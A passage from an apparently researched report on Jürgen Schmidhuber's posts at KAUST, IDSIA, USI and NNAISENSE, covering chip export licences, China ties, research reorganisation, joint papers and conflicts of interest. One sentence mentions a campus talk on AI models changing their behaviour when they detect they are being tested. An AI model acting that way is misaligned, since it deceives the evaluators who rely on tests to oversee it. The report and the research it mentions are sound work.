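Schmidhuber told Al-Monitor in 2024 that it was normal for KAUST's doctoral students to get excellent offers from AI laboratories abroad. These offers are partly a sign of success, since universities expect most of their students to leave after graduating, but they are a problem for a programme meant to build up AI in Saudi Arabia. Schmidhuber said, without giving numbers, that the Gulf states were "getting better and better" at hiring people back after some years abroad.

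A second obstacle was computing power. Large AI models need thousands of specialised processors called GPUs, and the best of these come from American companies. KAUST was building a supercomputer, Shaheen III, that would use them. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that KAUST would receive 3,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips (article reposted by Today in the Markets). DW's *US-China 'tech war'* (2023) reported that the United States had restricted exports of some chips to the Middle East to keep them from reaching China, but had not said which countries were affected.

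KAUST had close ties with China. In October 2023, Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues reported in the Financial Times article *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips* that many people at KAUST had warned its leaders that it could lose the supercomputer because of these ties. The immediate cause of their warnings was AceGPT, an Arabic language model that the KAUST mathematician Jinchao Xu had developed with two institutions in Shenzhen. Chinese researchers made up 34 percent of KAUST's postdocs, 20 percent of its students and 9 percent of its faculty. Chan had also signed agreements with universities in Shenzhen and had just co-written an essay arguing that America should stop trying to prevent China's rise.

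KAUST replied that AceGPT was one professor's project and had not run on its existing supercomputer. It also said it complied with US export rules and that only its own system administrators and the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, would have physical and system-level access to Shaheen III. These answers addressed the legal risk but did little to reduce the political risk, because US officials could still refuse or delay a licence if they disliked the relationship.

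Al-Monitor (2024) reported that the US was slowing exports of AI chips to the region by May 2024. That autumn KAUST's new president, Sir Edward Byrne, signalled that the university would cut its ties with China if they endangered its access to American chips. GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China* presented this as part of a wider Saudi shift, because the head of a state-backed investment company had made a similar promise in May. It is unclear whether KAUST ended any Chinese partnerships.

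KAUST finally took ownership of 2,800 Nvidia processors in October 2025 under a US export licence, and planned to open them to researchers in early 2026, according to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer* (2025). Its supercomputer, Shaheen III, ranked 18th in the world in November 2025. The licence also affects researchers' daily work. KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU*, a user guide, warns them that access is restricted while they travel in certain countries on a US export-control list, which includes China.

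The chips arrived about two years after the Financial Times reported that they were on their way. KAUST has not said how much of the delay was due to licensing. Schmidhuber spent his first four years at KAUST without the machine that was supposed to help him attract researchers.

### The reorganisation of 2024

By the time the chips arrived, KAUST had reorganised its AI research. On 1 July 2024 it announced a Center of Excellence for Generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), Arab News reported in *How Saudi Arabia’s KAUST is pushing the envelope on Generative AI possibilities* (2024). The Visual Computing Center, which had supplied the AI Initiative's first leaders, had closed the day before, according to Peter Wonka in *Visual Computing Center Videos*. Wonka, a professor there, moved to the new centre with his group but stayed in the same rooms.

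The new centre was one of four, and the others covered renewable energy, food security and health. KAUST presented them as part of a strategy to align research with national priorities, launched by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs its board. KAUST counted twelve research centres in March 2024 and listed four centres of excellence a year later. Schmidhuber's plan to place applied AI researchers in the twelve centres had therefore lost much of the structure it relied on within three years.

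Byrne, an Australian neuroscientist who had led King's College London, succeeded Chan in September 2024. He praised the four centres after becoming president, but KAUST had opened the AI centre two months before he took over, so the change of president cannot explain the reorganisation.

Bernard Ghanem became chair of the Center of Excellence for Generative AI and Schmidhuber became co-chair. This reversed their formal ranking in the AI Initiative, where KAUST still listed Schmidhuber as director and Ghanem as deputy in April 2024. It is unclear how much the change affected their influence.

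The centre's plans are more specific than the 2021 hiring call. Ghanem told Arab News that the centre would build models to analyse medical images, design drugs for Arab populations, interpret satellite data, optimise chemical reactions and tutor students. He also said the country lacked large datasets, trained people, investment and enough GPUs.

Safety received more attention than it had in 2021. KAUST planned a team for trustworthiness, and Ghanem promised research on it, though this seems to cover fairness and reliability more than the alignment of very capable systems. The subject did come up on campus in February 2026, when a visitor, Sahar Abdelnabi of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, presented work on how AI models change their behaviour when they detect that they are being tested (KAUST, 2026).

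### Does the AI Initiative still exist?

The AI Initiative probably no longer operates as a separate unit, though KAUST does not appear to have announced its end. The clearest sign is a change in who runs the Rising Stars in AI Symposium, an annual meeting for young researchers. The Initiative hosted the 2023 meeting, but the Center of Excellence for Generative AI led and organised the one in February 2026, according to KAUST's *Rising Stars in AI Symposium 2026* (2026). In November 2025, KAUST also named the new centre and KAUST Academy as examples of its commitment to AI, but not the Initiative.

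Schmidhuber's own titles suggest the same. KAUST's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, his profile in the computing division, lists him as professor, co-chair of the centre and head of his research group. A June 2026 conference biography, DLD's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, also names the centre and leaves out the Initiative. The university's main profile, KAUST's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, does include "Director, AI Initiative at KAUST, 2021" among his memberships, but it gives only starting years, so it doesn't show whether he still holds the post. According to the top of the same profile, he now expects the Center of Excellence for Generative AI to help bring about a new golden age of science, as he expected of the AI Initiative in 2021.

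## Combining the post with IDSIA, the University of Lugano and NNAISENSE

Schmidhuber kept several of his earlier posts when he moved to KAUST, but the university's own texts are inconsistent about which ones. KAUST's September 2021 announcement said he "was most recently scientific director" at IDSIA, which suggests he had left, but a CV on KAUST's website lists the post as "March 1995 - present".

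The CV is right. In May 2023, more than a year and a half after Schmidhuber started at KAUST, IDSIA's director referred to him as one of the institute's three scientific directors in USI's *Cesare Alippi appointed scientific director of IDSIA* (2023). USI, the Università della Svizzera italiana, is also called the University of Lugano and runs IDSIA with SUPSI, the region's university of applied sciences. SUPSI still listed Schmidhuber as a scientific director in 2026. The two universities are more reliable sources than KAUST on this point because IDSIA belongs to them.

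KAUST may have noticed the problem. The CV repeats the announcement's sentence about his career almost word for word, but changes "was most recently" to "is". KAUST's current profile is still confusing, as it describes him as director of IDSIA "before joining KAUST" but lists the scientific directorship among his memberships with no end date.

### How IDSIA is run

Part of the confusion comes from the word "director", which people have used loosely for Schmidhuber for years. ALaRI's *Schmidhuber Jürgen*, a staff page from another institute at USI, calls him IDSIA's director, while Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* calls him co-director. KAUST's first notice about his appointment also used "Director", which was strictly wrong by then because someone else was managing the institute.

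Andrea Rizzoli had worked at IDSIA since 1996. He succeeded Luca Maria Gambardella as interim head on 1 April 2020, and SUPSI made him the permanent director that December, according to USI's *Prof. Andrea Emilio Rizzoli has been appointed as Director of IDSIA* (2020). His appointment was the first under a new agreement between SUPSI and USI, which requires IDSIA's director to also be an adjunct professor at USI. He was to lead the institute through a four-year development plan.

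Rizzoli said in 2023 that Cesare Alippi, the newest scientific director, would join fellow directors Schmidhuber and Marco Zaffalon in "outlining future avenues of research" for IDSIA. Neither university appears to have published a fuller description of the scientific directors' role.

If that is most of the work, Schmidhuber could plausibly do it from Saudi Arabia, because much of research planning can be done by video call, while managing staff and budgets usually requires being nearby. This is an inference, but Alippi's case supports it. When IDSIA appointed him, he was already a professor at both USI and the Politecnico di Milano, and USI's pro-rector for internationalisation. IDSIA evidently doesn't expect its scientific directors to work only for the institute, though Milan is much closer to Lugano than Thuwal is.

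### What changed in 2021

Schmidhuber's role changed more at USI, where he had been a full professor since 2009. In 2021 he became an adjunct professor, a title universities usually give to people whose main job is elsewhere. His main post was now at KAUST, and Al-Monitor reports that he moved to Saudi Arabia in late 2021. USI's staff list for IDSIA still included him as an adjunct professor in 2026.

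Schmidhuber had combined posts in two countries before. According to ALaRI, he was a professor at the Technical University of Munich from 2004 to 2009, where he led a cognitive robotics group while also working at IDSIA. That was a research post, whereas at KAUST he also had to recruit professors and build up a university-wide programme.

Schmidhuber also kept a research group in Lugano. In his November 2021 hiring call, he told applicants for his KAUST group that they might also work with "my separate team in Switzerland". He told Al-Monitor in 2024 that KAUST had made the switch easy. Permission to keep the Swiss team may have been one reason, although he did not say so.

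### NNAISENSE and its sale

Schmidhuber also founded a company, NNAISENSE, with several colleagues in Lugano in September 2014. startup.ch, a directory of Swiss start-ups, describes it as an outgrowth of IDSIA. The company built neural networks to inspect, model and control industrial processes, with partners in steel and glass production, robotics, 3D printing and renewable energy. It worked with Audi on cars that learn to park and with the German automation company Festo on a soft robotic hand. In 2017 it won a NeurIPS contest called "Learning to Run".

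Schmidhuber was president of NNAISENSE until 2017 and then became its chief scientist, according to the CV on KAUST's website. The CV describes the company's purpose as "building the first practical general purpose AI", which is much more ambitious than industrial inspection.

On 2 October 2025 the German asset manager ACATIS, which managed about €10 billion, announced that it had bought all of NNAISENSE. ACATIS wanted the company's "Large Investing Model", which generates future scenarios for financial markets from company accounts, economic statistics and other data (ACATIS, 2025). NNAISENSE will develop the model only for ACATIS and keep its headquarters in Lugano. ACATIS did not disclose the price.

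Schmidhuber probably no longer has a role at NNAISENSE. ACATIS mentions him only as the leader of NNAISENSE's founders and quotes Faustino Gomez as chief executive. An undated European Commission biography, written after he became co-chair of KAUST's generative AI centre in 2024, calls him "co-founder and former president" and doesn't mention the post of chief scientist, which KAUST's profile lists without an end date. No announcement of his departure is known, and it is unclear whether he still owned shares at the time of the sale.

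According to the Commission's biography, he also founded a venture called juergen.AI and sits on the board of a company called Delvitech.

### The advisory post in Moscow

KAUST's pages also list Schmidhuber as chief scientific adviser to the AI Research Institute (AIRI), a non-profit organisation in Moscow, from 2021. His CV lists the post as continuing, but his current profile gives only the starting year. AIRI, which reports 266 employees and 36 research groups, does not mention him in its description of itself. Institutes often leave advisers out of such descriptions, so this is weak evidence that he has left, and his present status there is unknown.

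| | 2020 | End of 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAUST | none | director of the AI Initiative, professor | co-chair of the Center of Excellence for Generative AI, professor |
| IDSIA | scientific director | scientific director | scientific director |
| USI | full professor | adjunct professor | adjunct professor |
| NNAISENSE | chief scientist | chief scientist | probably none |
| AIRI | none | chief scientific adviser | unconfirmed |
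| Sakana AI | none | none | chief scientific adviser (from September) |

### What the two groups did together

The best argument for combining the posts is that researchers in Thuwal and Lugano could work together, and their papers show that they did. In the largest joint project, *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023) built groups of up to 129 AI models that solve problems by communicating, mainly in ordinary language. The design developed an idea Schmidhuber had published in 2015, in which one neural network learns to ask useful questions of another.

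In one experiment, the models answered questions about pictures. A language model generated smaller questions, and three vision models answered each one. After a fixed number of rounds, the language model summarised the conversation, and a second language model used the summary to choose the final answer. The group got 67.4 percent of the test questions right, against 60.3 percent for the best single model in the comparison. A "democratic" version, in which the vision models voted on the answer, did worse, perhaps because the vision models were poor at understanding language.

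Sixteen of the 26 authors gave KAUST as an affiliation, and another eight gave IDSIA but not KAUST. The KAUST researchers ran all the published experiments, many of which involved images or video, where the university was already strong. The eight in Lugano contributed mainly to the writing, Ghanem advised, and Schmidhuber led the project. Zhuge and colleagues thanked only the European Research Council and the Swiss National Science Foundation for funding, though KAUST presumably paid its own researchers.

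Two of the coordinators, Francesco Faccio and Dylan Ashley, belonged to both institutions. Ashley is the clearest example of a shared student because USI still listed him as a doctoral student in 2026 and he had given KAUST as an affiliation on papers since 2023.

Both of them also worked on a paper with a third partner, the Saudi data authority SDAIA. In *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems*, Wang, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) studied programs that pass a task through several language models in turn. When the final answer is wrong, it is hard to tell which step needs to change. Their method works backwards from the answer and uses a language model to write feedback for each step, taking into account the step's other inputs. A language model then rewrites the instructions for the steps, and the program keeps the new version only if it does better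 on a set of test questions. The method beat three existing ones on two standard sets of reasoning problems.

Wenyi Wang of KAUST and Hisham Alyahya of SDAIA's National Center for AI shared first authorship of the paper. KAUST and SDAIA had made broad promises to do research together, and the paper is a small but concrete result.

### Who gets the credit

Other papers were less of a joint effort than their lists of affiliations suggest. In *SwitchHead*, Csordás, Piękos and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to run transformers with less computation and memory. A transformer compares words by calculating several tables of numbers in each layer, and each table grows with the square of the passage's length. SwitchHead calculates fewer tables and compensates by choosing among several small sets of weights for each word. One model with 262 million weights needed 4 tables per layer instead of 16.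 It used 44 percent of the computation and 27 percent of the memory of a standard transformer, and predicted text equally well.

The paper has four authors. Piotr Piękos was at KAUST, and Schmidhuber listed both KAUST and IDSIA. Róbert Csordás and Kazuki Irie listed Stanford and Harvard, respectively, but added a footnote that they had done the work at IDSIA. If each author counts for a quarter of the paper and Schmidhuber's quarter is split evenly, KAUST gets 37.5 percent of the credit. IDSIA gets 12.5 percent based on the printed affiliations, or 62.5 percent based on where people did the work.

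KAUST's share is smaller still in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2025). To measure when a language model is doing something complex, the paper trains networks to predict their own future internal states. These states were easy to predict when the network recited memorised sequences or processed random noise, and harder when it had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar artificial language. Vincent Herrmann was at IDSIA and Csordás at Stanford, so KAUST's name appears only because of Schmidhuber, and the same method of counting would give it a sixth of the credit.

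Many universities count a paper in full if any author lists them as an affiliation. KAUST does not appear to have explained how it calculated the NeurIPS totals that Schmidhuber used to promote it. If it counted papers this way, work done largely in Lugano could have raised its totals after 2021 without any growth at its Thuwal campus.

### Divided time and conflicts of interest

At the end of 2021 Schmidhuber had roles at five organisations in three countries. None of them has published how much time he was supposed to give it. KAUST's AI Initiative would have suffered most if he had too little time, because recruiting professors takes a lot of personal attention. But the slow growth in KAUST's faculty can't be attributed to his other jobs, because the faculty figures cover every subject, not just AI.

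The Lugano group may have lost more than KAUST did. Of the eight IDSIA researchers on the 2023 paper who had no KAUST affiliation, only the doctoral student Aditya Ramesh was on USI's staff list for the institute in 2026. Some turnover is normal as doctoral students graduate, and the list may leave out people employed by SUPSI. Still, the list is consistent with the team having shrunk after its leader moved abroad.

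Schmidhuber's position at NNAISENSE created a possible conflict of interest. He was the company's chief scientist when he took charge of KAUST's plans for AI research and entrepreneurship, some of which were close to the company's work. NNAISENSE had shown its soft robotic hand with Festo in 2019, and two years later he was recruiting researchers in soft robotics for KAUST. He also listed NNAISENSE among his five affiliations on the 2023 paper. None of this is improper in itself, and his industrial experience may have been part of his appeal to KAUST. There is no evidence that KAUST gave the company money or contracts.

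If Schmidhuber has left NNAISENSE, that conflict is over, but his new role at Sakana AI raises a similar one. The company's laboratory for recursive self-improvement overlaps with his research, so a result in that field could be valuable to both Sakana AI and KAUST. KAUST does not appear to have said how it would decide who owns such a result.
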